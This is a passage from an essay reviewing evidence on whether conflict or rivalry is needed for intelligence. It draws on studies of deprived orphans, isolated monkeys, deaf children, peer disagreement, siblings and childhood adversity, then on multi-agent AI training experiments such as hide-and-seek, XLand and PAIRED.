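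The Romanian adoptees' brains were also 8.6 per cent smaller, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about 3 cubic centimetres. Brain size statistically accounted for roughly half of the difference in IQ. Mackes and colleagues found that none of birth weight, adult height, weight at adoption or genes linked to brain size explained the effect of time in the institution. But weight is only a rough guide to nutrition, and nobody had recorded what the children ate. *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation*, a later paper on the same adults, found less white matter, which connects different parts of the brain, but no difference in its fine structure.

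### What recovery means for a claim of necessity

The British study includes people who spent roughly their first year in cots in Romanian orphanages and grew up to have a normal range of abilities. Their cases refute the claim that a child needs attentive care in the first year to develop general intelligence. Early deprivation may have lowered their IQs by some points, but it did not prevent them from developing general intelligence.

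These studies don't refute the claim that a child needs other people at some point in her development, because everyone who recovered did so among people. Most of the British families were well off, and only one adoption broke down. In Bucharest, 37 of the 65 foster children whom the researchers could follow had left their original foster family by the last assessment in their teens. This may help explain why the average IQ there was still only about 73 at 18, while most of the adoptees in Britain ended up in the normal range. The studies also used different tests and chose the children differently, so their results are only loosely comparable.

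Low scores do not prove necessity either, because a person with a low IQ can still have a broad range of abilities. But a few of the young people in Bucharest were too impaired to complete the test. Deprivation may have narrowed their range of abilities as well as lowered their rank, although an unrecognised medical condition could have contributed.

### Better care inside the orphanage

Moving to a foster family changes a child's food, home and neighbourhood as well as her caregivers. An experiment in three St Petersburg orphanages for young children, which a Russian and American team reported in 2008, came closer to changing only the children's social environment. In one orphanage, the team trained the staff to respond warmly to the children and reorganised care so that each child lived in a smaller group and saw the same few caregivers every day. In another, it only trained the staff.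 The third carried on as before. Nutrition and medical care stayed largely the same in all three.

The children's physical, mental and social development improved most in the orphanage that had both the training and the new organisation. The team did not assign children to the orphanages at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the Bucharest experiment. But together the two studies make a good case, because each addresses a doubt about the other. A foster family in Bucharest could have helped by providing better meals, but the St Petersburg orphanages did not provide them. The St Petersburg children could have differed from the start, but randomisation made that unlikely in Bucharest. *Case report* concludes from such research that the way adults in institutions treat children causes most of the harm, and that genes, birth circumstances, food and medical care also have some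 effect.

This comes closest to testing the effect of social contact itself. The contact was friendly, as caregivers talked and played with the children more and became people they could rely on. The programme did not give the children opponents, and in a smaller group each child would have had fewer competitors for the caregiver's attention.

### Monkeys that grew up alone

Raising a child in isolation for research would be unethical, but the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues raised rhesus monkeys this way. *Differential effect of early enrichment and deprivation on learning* (Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz, 1973) compared partly isolated monkeys with monkeys from enriched surroundings on three kinds of task. In two-choice discrimination, a monkey learns which of two objects leads to a reward. In a delayed-response problem, it has to remember for a short time where the reward is. In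 an oddity task, it has to pick the object that differs from the rest, so it cannot succeed by always choosing the same object.

The isolated monkeys did as well as the others on the discrimination and delayed-response problems but worse on the complex oddity tasks. Their early lives seem to have left basic learning and memory intact but harmed their ability to apply a more abstract rule. They had missed stimulation as well as company, so the result can't show which they needed for the oddity tasks.

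Gluck and colleagues also found that enriched monkeys did better when tested where they lived than when tested in the room next door. If a change of room can lower a monkey's score, some of what looks like low intelligence in deprived animals or children may be fear or distraction.

Monkeys that had grown up without companions could still learn where to find a reward, but the damage to their social behaviour was much worse. Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, studied females that had grown up without their mothers and without early contact with other young monkeys. When these females had infants, they were distinctly deficient in basic maternal behaviour.

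Researchers tried to repair this damage by showing isolated monkeys photographs of other monkeys together, introducing them gradually to monkeys of their own age, and giving them electric shocks when they failed to approach others. These methods had little success. In the early 1970s Harlow and Stephen Suomi had better results with younger companions that posed no threat. The younger monkeys clung to the isolated monkeys and played with them instead of attacking, and the isolated monkeys began to behave more normally.

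These experiments suggest that a monkey doesn't need rivals in its own lifetime to learn simple things, but they don't show that its species could have evolved the ability to learn without rivals. They also test only a narrow range of what a mind can do, because the monkeys live in cages and face problems that an experimenter has chosen.

### Deaf children without a full language

Children in orphanages lose affection and language together, whereas deaf children with hearing parents sometimes lose mainly language. Their families may love them and look after them well, but children who cannot hear speech may go for years without a full language if nobody at home signs.

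One ability that suffers is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it with a story about a false belief. In one such story, a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. A child who understands false beliefs knows that the boy will look for it in the cupboard when he comes back.

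Deaf children whose language is delayed are also late to understand false beliefs, according to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025). They are late even on tests that use as few words as possible, so their difficulty is not just in following the question. Children who know more words do better, and so do those who understand sentences that contain another statement, such as "he thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard".

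Another possible explanation is that these children have not seen enough of other people's behaviour. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested this idea with deaf adults who had never learned a full language and communicated with their own gestures, known as homesign. The adults had watched people interact all their lives but had not come to understand false beliefs.

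Deaf children who came together in new schools in Nicaragua in the late 1970s and the 1980s began to create a sign language, and each new group of pupils made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the oldest signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and believing. They also did worse on false-belief tests than signers about ten years younger, who had learned a later form of the language. Two years after the first tests, the older signers had learned more of these signs and understood false beliefs better.

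The older signers had lived among other people for about ten years longer than the younger ones, and had presumably argued more, bargained more and met more people who tried to cheat them. If experience of conflict were enough to teach people how others think, the older signers should have been better at it. This evidence counts against the idea that conflict is sufficient for theory of mind, though the groups were small and theory of mind is only one part of intelligence.

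Language may not be sufficient either. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people on harder tests, such as those of understanding sarcasm or a double bluff. The few who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. The review warns that the deaf participants also had more trouble with the control questions, and that the tests may have depended on reading ability.

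### Did the orphans lack conflict?

Orphans may not lack conflict, although anyone who cites them as evidence that intelligence needs conflict assumes that they do. In 2001 Romania still had 205 institutions that each housed at least 100 children. Where many children depend on a few adults, each child competes with the others for food, comfort and attention. Toddlers who share a room and a handful of toys probably fight over them too. Babies who spent the whole day in separate cots would have had less direct conflict, but they also had less of every other kind of contact.

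The Bucharest project placed its 68 foster children with 56 families, so most of them did not share a home with another child from the study. Some foster parents had children of their own, but a foster child would usually have had fewer rivals for an adult's attention than in the institution. The foster children's IQ scores rose, but they had also gained a steady caregiver, more conversation and a more varied life, so the rise cannot be attributed to having fewer rivals. For the same reason, the low scores of the children who stayed in the institution do not show that they needed more conflict.

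The evidence from institutions supports the claim that children need responsive people who talk to them, at least to reach normal human ability. But no study of deprived infants removed conflict while keeping care, language and stimulation in place.

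## Whether quarrels, rivalry and threat help children think

Children in ordinary families are better evidence about conflict than orphans are, because they get care, language and stimulation and still differ in how much they quarrel. In experiments, psychologists have also made children disagree about a puzzle and then tested whether the children understood it better.

In this research, "conflict" can mean two sisters arguing about which glass holds more juice, the same sisters fighting over who gets the juice, or a father hitting them both. Nearly all the findings that conflict helps children think concern the first kind. Strictly speaking, that is disagreement rather than conflict, because both girls want the right answer and neither acts against the other's aims.

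### Piaget's equals and Vygotsky's helper

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that a child's understanding grows when she meets a fact or an opinion that contradicts a simple view that has worked well enough so far. The contradiction bothers her, and she resolves it by building a better view. Piaget thought that other children were especially useful for this, because a child may simply accept what an adult tells her but will argue with an equal.

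His Soviet contemporary Lev Vygotsky thought that children learn most from a more able partner, either an adult or another child. He called the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with such a partner the zone of proximal development. A boy who can't yet tie his shoelaces but manages it when his sister guides him is working in that zone.

Piaget's and Vygotsky's theories both predict that children learn from working with someone who sees the problem differently, as Tudge (1992) points out in *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration*, but they give different reasons. In Piaget's theory, children learn from the clash itself, so a partner who is equally wrong might be enough, whereas Vygotsky's theory requires a partner who knows more, and who can simply help. According to Arcidiacono and Perret-Clermont, in *Revisiting the piagetian test of conservation of quantities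 of liquid*, Piaget himself seldom tested the effects of cooperation between people with different views.

His followers did, mostly with his own test of conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. An experimenter pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one and asks whether the amount is still the same. Younger children often say there is more, because the water stands higher. Most children get it right from about age seven, according to Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)*.

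### Can two wrong answers make a right one?

*Social interaction and the development of cognitive operations* (Doise, Mugny and Perret-Clermont, 1975) reports two experiments. In the first, pairs of children solved a spatial task that children of the same age could not solve alone. In the second, children who had failed a test of conservation of liquids came to understand conservation after working on a related task with others.

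These results do not show that disagreement helped, because the children may have learned conservation from a group member who already understood it. In the usual experiment, researchers pair a child who understands conservation with one who doesn't, and the two must agree on an answer. The second child usually learns it and, according to Tudge's review, still gives correct answers up to a month later.

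*The role of external and cognitive conflict in children's conservation learning* (Bodlakova Ward, 1988) describes a 1975 experiment by Botwin and Murray. They put three children who understood conservation in a group with two who did not and told them to agree on their answers. Other children watched from about ten feet away while an experimenter distracted them with questions about school. The watchers and the participants both improved, and taking part in the argument had no significant advantage over overhearing it, which makes copying a likely explanation.

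In *When Two Wrongs Make a Right* (1982), Ames and Murray presented children who did not understand conservation with a wrong answer that conflicted with their own. For example, one child might think that the tall glass holds more because the water is higher, and another that the wide glass does because the water spreads further. Some children discussed the problem with a partner, while others met the conflicting answer in another way, such as by watching another child give it. All the groups improved, and the children who talked with a partner improved most. Ames and Murray concluded that wrong information can lead a child to the right answer if it conflicts with what she already believes.

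Ames and Murray's result is the best evidence for Piaget's side, since neither child in a pair had the answer to pass on. But the gains were modest. Bodlakova Ward notes that the most successful group averaged only 8.25 after the experiment, on a scale from 0 to 18. She also objects that Ames and Murray never measured whether the children felt any conflict. A child may not notice that two answers contradict each other, or may not be bothered by it.

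Later attempts gave mixed results. Tudge lists several studies of pairs in which neither child understood conservation, and the children improved in some studies but not in others. McBride (1991), in *Conservation through conflict*, gave 136 children aged 5 to 8 ordinary conservation problems and story versions of them. Half heard stories in which two characters disagreed and both were wrong, and the other half heard stories without a disagreement. For length, the story with the disagreement was easier than the ordinary problem, while the story without one was not. For liquid, the versions did not differ significantly in difficulty. The children who heard a disagreement took no part in it, so their position was closer to a language model's in pretraining than to that of a child in a quarrel.

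Bodlakova Ward's own experiment went against Piaget. She randomly assigned 100 children in kindergarten and first grade to a control group or to one of three groups that watched videos of two adults judging whether a piece of clay still weighed the same after it changed shape. Depending on the group, the adults always agreed, disagreed half the time or always disagreed. Children who saw the adults always agree learned the most. The children who best predicted what the adults would say also scored highest afterwards, even on a new task with different material.

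However, two adults who agree on the right answer give a child more correct information than two who contradict each other, so the experiment shows that clear teaching works better than a confusing dispute. It doesn't measure how much a dispute adds when there is no teacher. It also supports Peter Bryant's 1982 argument that a child can learn from a conflict between two methods that something is wrong, but not which method to give up.

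### Arguing a child out of the right answer

In Tudge's experiment, nobody told the children who was right. He asked 153 children aged 5 to 9 to predict which way a balance beam would tip when weights hung at various distances from its centre. He sorted the children by the rule they used, numbered from 1 to 6. A child using rule 2 looks only at the number of weights. A child using rule 4 also considers distance, but only if both sides have the same number of weights. Rule 6, multiplying weight by distance, always gives the right answer, but none of the children used it.

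Some children then worked alone, some with a partner who used the same rule, and some with a partner who used a better or worse one. Partners who made different predictions had to explain their reasons and agree on an answer. The experimenter kept the beam fixed and never told them whether they were right. He tested the children individually a few days later and again at least four weeks after that. His main analysis used only one member of each pair to avoid counting the same conversation twice.

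| Child's situation | Average rule before | Average rule at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Partner used the same rule | 3.16 | 2.79 |
| Partner used a better rule | 2.42 | 3.11 |
| Partner used a worse rule | 4.29 | 3.65 |

Children with a more able partner improved by about two-thirds of a rule, their partners got worse by nearly as much, and both changes lasted. Earlier researchers had rarely seen children get worse, which Tudge attributes to how those researchers chose the pairs. A child who understands conservation is usually sure of it, so she wins the argument. On the balance beam, some of the better rules left a child guessing about certain problems, and a confident partner with a worse rule could talk her out of what she knew. In the six pairs where the better rule gave a definite answer and the worse one did not, every weaker partner improved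 and no stronger partner declined.

Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a child who scores unusually high on one test tends to score lower on the next, whatever happens in between. Among children who started with rule 5, four of the eight who worked alone also declined. But chance does not easily explain why the changes depended on whether a child was persuaded. Stronger partners who accepted the other child's reasoning fell by 1.33 rules on average, while those who did not stayed about level. Weaker partners who accepted the better reasoning rose by 1.10 rules, and the others hardly changed.

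So a disagreement can spread a mistake as easily as it corrects one, and this can also happen when language models debate. Tudge warned that his result may apply only where children get no feedback. In related work, he told children whether they had been right and found no sign of decline. Feedback is an important difference between these arguments and games like Go or chess, where the rules decide who has won. Children arguing about a balance beam find out who is right only if someone releases it.

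### Structured disagreement in the classroom

Teachers can organise disagreement so that it is less likely to go wrong. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000) promote one such method in *Constructive Controversy*. In a typical lesson, two pupils prepare the case for a proposal and two prepare the case against it. Each pair presents its side and criticises the other's. Then the pairs swap sides, and finally all four drop their positions and write a joint report.

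In *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), sixth-graders who learned this way achieved and remembered more than pupils who studied alone or in groups that tried to avoid disagreement. They also looked for more information and understood both points of view more accurately. But in Smith, Johnson and Johnson's *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, 36 engineering students spent five days on each of two issues, hazardous waste and energy production, and learned about as much with controversy as without it. *Energizing Learning* (2009) combines the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and finds that controversy generally helps. David and Roger Johnson, who wrote it, also developed the method, so an independent analysis would be more convincing.

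Johnson and colleagues compared disagreement with rivalry by giving pupils the same material to learn through cooperative controversy, in which they disagreed without trying to beat each other, in a debate, or alone. The controversy groups went over the material most, searched hardest for more information and changed their minds most often. The pupils who debated came second and those who worked alone came last. These results support the view that opponents help, but they also show pupils doing better without rivalry. However, the measures concern how pupils worked and felt rather than how intelligent they became.

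The way people disagree affects how much they learn, even when the content of the disagreement stays the same. In 2007, Darnon, Doll and Butera had students discuss a text with a partner over a computer. The researchers wrote the partner's messages, and the partner always disagreed with the student. In one version the partner wondered whether another answer might be right, and in the other the partner told the student that she was wrong. Students learned more when the partner wondered about another answer. In another experiment, researchers told some students that they were there to learn and others that they had to outperform the other students. Those told they were there to learn did better when their partner disagreed with them, but there was no difference between the groups when the partner agreed.

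A likely reason is that disagreement raises the question of who is cleverer as well as which answer is right. Someone who worries about looking less clever may defend her answer whatever the evidence, or give in to a partner who seems more competent. Either way she stops thinking about the problem. Rivalry may not have this drawback for a program, because a program that doesn't feel embarrassment could compete and keep working on the problem.

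### Brothers, sisters and false beliefs

Siblings compete for years for toys, space and their parents' attention. If this rivalry teaches children how other people think, children with siblings should develop a theory of mind sooner. Josef Perner, Ted Ruffman and Susan Leekam found this pattern in *Theory of Mind Is Contagious* (1994). Three- and four-year-olds from larger families were better at predicting what a character in a story would do because of a false belief.

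In a 1998 study of English and Japanese children by Ruffman, Perner and colleagues, only older siblings seemed to help children understand false beliefs. Younger siblings grab toys too, so they should also have helped if quarrelling were enough. Older siblings can explain things, lead games of make-believe and talk about what people want, much like Vygotsky's more able partner. They are also harder to outwit, so the finding doesn't completely rule out rivalry. A 2018 meta-analysis by Rory Devine and Claire Hughes found only a small link between the number of siblings and understanding false beliefs.

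Counting siblings tells us little about what happens between them. In a study published in 1991, Judy Dunn and colleagues observed 50 children at home at 33 months old and tested them seven months later. Children who had cooperated more with their siblings, and whose families had talked more about feelings and their causes, understood other people better. In 2003, Rebecca Foote and Heather Holmes-Lonergan studied quarrels between siblings. Children who argued by referring to what their sibling wanted ("you can have it when I've finished") did better on false-belief tests, and those who fought without giving any reasons did worse. The study was small, and understanding other people may lead children to argue this way rather than result from it, since a child who already understands her brother's wishes will find it easier to refer to them.

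Any help siblings give is mostly in making children understand false beliefs earlier. Children without siblings also learn to understand them, usually no later than the first few years of school.

### Children without siblings

Children without siblings are a natural test of whether intelligence needs rivalry at home. In 1986, Toni Falbo and Denise Polit published a meta-analysis of 115 studies of such children. The only children scored about as well on intelligence as firstborns and children from two-child families, and better than children from larger families.

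In 2023, Alice Goisis and colleagues found the same pattern in newer data, comparing British children from four groups born between 1946 and the early 2000s. At about age 10 or 11, only children did roughly as well on cognitive tests as children with one sibling and better than those with several. The families of only children changed considerably over this period. For example, only children in the most recent group were more likely to have separated parents.

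Families with one child differ from families with five in education, money and health, so comparing them can't show that siblings lower intelligence. Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes tried to avoid this problem using the IQ scores of Norwegian men called up for military service. The sex of the first two children is a matter of chance, and parents more often have a third when both are the same sex. Extra children born for this reason had no clear effect on IQ. When a twin birth brought an unexpected extra child, the older children's IQ was somewhat lower. Neither comparison suggests that having another sibling to compete with makes children more intelligent.

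Supporters of rivalry can fairly reply that children with more siblings get less time with their parents, which could hide a benefit of having rivals. They can also fairly point out that an only child still argues with her parents and competes with classmates. The evidence from only children refutes the claim that intelligence needs rivals at home, but nobody has found a group of healthy, well-educated people who grew up without any conflict.

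### Violence at home

Kate McLaughlin, Margaret Sheridan and Hilary Lambert proposed in 2014 that researchers should distinguish threat from deprivation, because the two probably affect the developing brain in different ways. A deprived child has too little to learn from, while a threatened child learns to look out for danger, which should mainly change how she responds to fear. A child whose parents talk and read to her but beat each other up has experienced threat without much deprivation.

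In 2021, Dylan Johnson and colleagues published a meta-analysis of how threat and deprivation are each related to executive functioning, which includes holding information in mind (working memory), resisting impulses and switching between tasks. It covered more than 80 groups of children and adolescents. Those who had experienced deprivation scored about 0.5 standard deviations lower on working memory and 0.4 lower on resisting impulses. Those who had experienced threat scored about 0.3 lower on both. A gap of 0.3 means that the average child exposed to threat scores below about 62 per cent of the comparison group. The two kinds of adversity did not clearly differ in how they related to task switching.

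So threat does less damage to these abilities than deprivation does, but the association is still negative. If every kind of hostility improved thinking, children who experienced more of it should score higher. These findings are observational, so poverty, genes or the deprivation that often accompanies violence could account for part of the difference.

A better defense of the claim is that a violent father is nothing like a well-matched opponent. His daughter can't win and may not be able to learn anything that would help her, so if children learn most from well-matched opponents, she should learn very little from him. This defense is reasonable, but it narrows the claim from conflict in general to contests that a child sometimes wins and in which she isn't too frightened to think.

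### Skills that harsh conditions might sharpen

Bruce Ellis, Willem Frankenhuis and others think that most researchers who study adversity look for damage and therefore find it. In their "hidden talents" approach, children adapt to the world they live in. A boy in a dangerous neighbourhood needs to notice quickly who is angry, who is in charge and when to leave. He may become better at this than a boy from a safe suburb, but a standard test with abstract shapes would not measure this skill.

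In an early result that looked promising, Chiraag Mittal, Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues reported in 2015 that adults with unpredictable childhoods were better than others at switching between tasks but worse at resisting impulses. Both differences appeared only when the researchers first made the participants feel uncertain, for instance with a news story about a bad economy. A childhood can also be unpredictable without conflict, as when a parent keeps moving house or changing jobs.

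Frankenhuis and colleagues tested the effects of violence more directly in a preregistered study published in 2020. About 200 Dutch adults had to memorise and reason about which of several people were dominant and which were older. The researchers expected those who had experienced more violence to do better with dominance. On the whole, these people remembered less well than others and reasoned about as well. Those currently involved in violence themselves did remember dominance better, but not age, so even where fighting seemed to sharpen a skill, the benefit was limited to one kind of fact about people.

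Larger studies have mostly found abilities that adversity left intact rather than abilities it improved. Ethan Young and colleagues tested 618 adolescents in 2022. Some who did worse on an abstract test of working memory caught up with their peers when the test used familiar, realistic material, but did not overtake them. In 2024, Stefan Vermeent and colleagues analysed data on a large sample of American children aged 9 and 10. Those exposed to more threat at home, such as fights within the family, processed information more slowly across all the tasks. After accounting for this, the researchers found that these children's specific abilities, such as switching attention or mentally rotating an object, were neither better nor worse than other children's. A 2025 study by Vermeent and colleagues of adversity and working memory in Dutch adults was inconclusive.

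## Experiments with competing agents in games and simulated worlds

Researchers can roughly compare how the same program develops with and without rivals, which they can't do with a child. Few of the best-known experiments with competing agents make this comparison. Most show only that a program gets better at a contest by taking part in it.

### Sorting numbers against hostile tests

Daniel Hillis made an early comparison of learning with and without opponents in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). His programs were sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are the wrong way round. A network can sort three numbers in three steps by comparing the first two, then the last two, then the first two again. This turns 3, 1, 2 into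 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, and the last step changes nothing.

Short networks for sorting 16 numbers are hard to find. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 steps, and they conjectured that this was the best possible. Others then reduced this to 63, 62 and, in 1969, 60.

Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks. The computer scored each network by how many test lists it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population produced the next generation. As a head start, he gave every network the same first 32 steps as most of the shortest known networks. The best network that evolved this way had 65 steps. Populations tended to settle on one decent solution, and the tests soon became so easy that nearly every network passed them.

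He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network next to it failed to sort. If many networks had the same weakness, tests that exposed it multiplied, and networks with that weakness then did worse. The best network now had 61 steps, one more than the record.

This is evidence that opposition can help a search. But Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and from place to place without letting them evolve, and he described only the evolving tests in detail because they had given the most interesting results. His figures therefore don't show how much of the gain came from opposition and how much from variety. Too much opposition can also be a problem, because a test that every network fails can't show which network is best. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) evolved sorting networks again,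 and its results suggest that milder parasites can work better.

### Champions of one game

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and behaviour of virtual creatures that competed in pairs for control of a cube. Some evolved arms to grab it, and others evolved to block their opponent. At about the same time, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. It came close to the level of the best human players, who changed some of their opening moves because of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. After three days of self-play, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

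Like the original AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, but its developers had to train a separate network for each game.

### Wrestlers that keep their balance

Bansal, Pachocki, Sutskever and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested whether a skill learned from fighting was useful without an opponent. They trained simulated humanoids to wrestle in a ring, where each tried to knock the other over or push it out. At first the wrestlers also earned rewards for basic skills such as standing up, but the researchers phased these out early in training so that only the result of the match counted. The wrestlers learned a stable stance, and some learned to charge with their heads. In one run, a wrestler at the edge of the ring learned to step aside when its opponent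 charged.

The researchers then put a wrestler in the ring alone and pushed it with a simulated wind, and did the same to a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. The wind pushed every 50 time steps and faded in between, and each trial lasted at most 500 steps. The table shows how long each humanoid stayed up on average.

| Strength of push | Wrestler | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 steps | 179 steps |
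| 300 | 327 steps | 139 steps |
| 400 | 247 steps | 116 steps |
| 500 | 181 steps | 103 steps |
| 600 | 123 steps | 95 steps |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walker at most wind strengths, although it had never encountered wind before. Its training clearly transferred, but only from one kind of push to another. The comparison also favours the wrestler, because opponents had pushed it throughout its training, while nothing had ever pushed the walker. A humanoid trained to stand in random gusts might have done at least as well. Bansal and colleagues didn't train one, so their test can't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of being pushed.

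The wrestlers could also become too used to one opponent. After long training, some were good against a familiar style but did poorly against wrestlers from a separate training run. Practice against old versions of the opponent helped. In matches between humanoids trained in different ways, those that had faced only the latest version of their opponent won 25 per cent of the time, and those that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63 per cent.

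### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is probably the most famous demonstration of an autocurriculum. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020), one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Agents can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gains 1 point at every moment when all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 point when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' scores are the reverse. Agents earn no points for touching a box, but they lose points if they stray too far.

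The strategies developed in six stages. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building.

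The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let an agent move itself, and any box it was holding, even when it was off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box as well as the ramps before they built their fort.

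Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved, as Leibo and colleagues had predicted. But the strategies also depended on the world the agents were in. With random walls, all six stages appeared even with only one agent on each side. Without the walls, only two stages appeared, although the two agents opposed each other just as much. Baker and colleagues also thought the full version had probably run out of new strategies after the sixth stage.

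In the main experiments, the hiders and seekers all used the same network, so they were not fully independent agents. Separate networks went through the same six stages but needed more games.

### Did hide-and-seek make the agents more capable?

Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five tests to do alone. They compared the results with those of agents that started from scratch and agents trained by a simple form of curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. In four of the tests, all three kinds of agent kept learning, so the comparison showed whether earlier training gave an agent a better start. In the fifth, a counting test, the researchers froze the agent and trained only a small addition that read the answer from its memory.

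| Test | What the agent had to do | Agents trained in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both other groups |
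| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended level with them |

Training in hide-and-seek gave the agents an advantage on three of the five tests, though Baker and colleagues describe the differences as "not drastic". The hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games learning to build shelters from boxes, but this gave them no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder.

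The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. In lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than agents from the first, so memory and navigation improved as the contest went on. But agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use boxes or ramps, did about as well on the two building tests as later agents. They were also much better at counting than all the later agents, which had lost the ability.

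Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents learned their skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse. An agent may learn the whole routine of moving boxes before the seekers wake up without learning anything as general as how to enclose a space. If so, better learning methods or more varied games might produce more transfer. But the tests were already as close to the game as they could reasonably be, with the same kinds of objects and controls. If six rounds of invention gave only a slight advantage on these tests, they are weak evidence that rivalry leads to general intelligence.

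### Many games instead of one

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tried to get more breadth by training agents on a huge number of different games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, the simulated 3D space they built for this. A program creates each task by combining a landscape, a goal for each player and a choice of other players. Goals are built from simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere or being near a black cube while the opponent can't see you. Two players have to work together if they share a goal, but have to fight if they want the same cube on different floors.

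Other agents were present throughout training and testing. Every test game was for two or three players, and the program made the training tasks in much the same way. Some of the other players stood still or moved at random, but others were capable agents from earlier rounds of training. Before using a task, the system checked that it was neither too easy nor too hard for the learner and that random behaviour wouldn't earn a good score. As the learner improved, this filter selected stronger opponents and games that the researchers classed as more competitive.

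A game can count as competitive by their measure even when the players have no conflict, however. The measure is the share of situations in which another player earns nothing, out of those in which at least one player earns a reward. Suppose you want to hold a sphere and I want to stand near a pyramid. Each of us may succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes. At least one of us succeeds in three of them, and only one of us succeeds in two of those three, so the game counts as two-thirds competitive even though neither of us has any reason to get in the other's way.

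The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test tasks, including all those that people could do. On nine-tenths of the test games, it reached at least 82 per cent of the researchers' estimate of the best possible score. It could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never practised. After about 30 minutes of further training on a new task, it often improved a great deal, whereas agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

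This is much broader than skill at one game. The agent trained with many rivals, but it also had cooperative games, a vast range of landscapes and a filter that kept tasks at the right level of difficulty. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter from the early part of training, performance fell sharply. They did not train a similar agent without opponents, so we can't tell from their results how much the opponents contributed. They also tested the agent only inside XLand, and an agent that does well there can't read a sentence or add two numbers.

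### Rising difficulty without a rival player

Other researchers have tried to keep tasks at the right difficulty without putting a rival in the learner's world. In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. POET periodically creates new courses by making small changes to existing ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard and that differ from the rest. It also tests each walker on other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

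Walkers in POET eventually handled courses that the researchers could not train a walker to complete directly. For the most difficult courses, training on gradually harder versions of the same course also failed. The walkers needed skills they had picked up on other courses, sometimes ones that looked like detours. POET does include a kind of competition, because a better walker replaces a worse one, but the walkers never meet and cannot obstruct each other.

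In PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues published in 2020, the adversary designs levels instead of playing in them. It builds a maze that two learners try to solve: the protagonist, which the researchers want to improve, and the antagonist, which is on the adversary's side. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference estimates the protagonist's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score. Like the regret-rewarded teacher in Jiang and colleagues' framework, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners fail it.

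Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with an adversary that was rewarded only when the learner failed. That adversary tended to build mazes that were impossible or far too hard, and its learner did badly on unfamiliar ones. The learner trained with PAIRED did better than both that learner and one trained on random mazes. So an adversary can be useful, but only when its reward favors problems that somebody can solve, which a good teacher would also set.

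Prioritized Level Replay, which Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel introduced, has no adversary. In the version later researchers usually use, the computer creates levels at random and estimates the learner's regret on each. It keeps an archive of the levels with the highest regret, and the learner practises on those. A new level replaces the lowest-regret level in the archive if its own regret is higher, so levels the learner has mastered drop out.

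In 2021 Jiang, Dennis and colleagues directly compared replay with PAIRED. Learners trained with replay did better on unfamiliar mazes and on racetracks modelled on Formula One circuits. Adding replay to PAIRED improved its results. POET's walkers faced different tasks, so their scores are not comparable with these.

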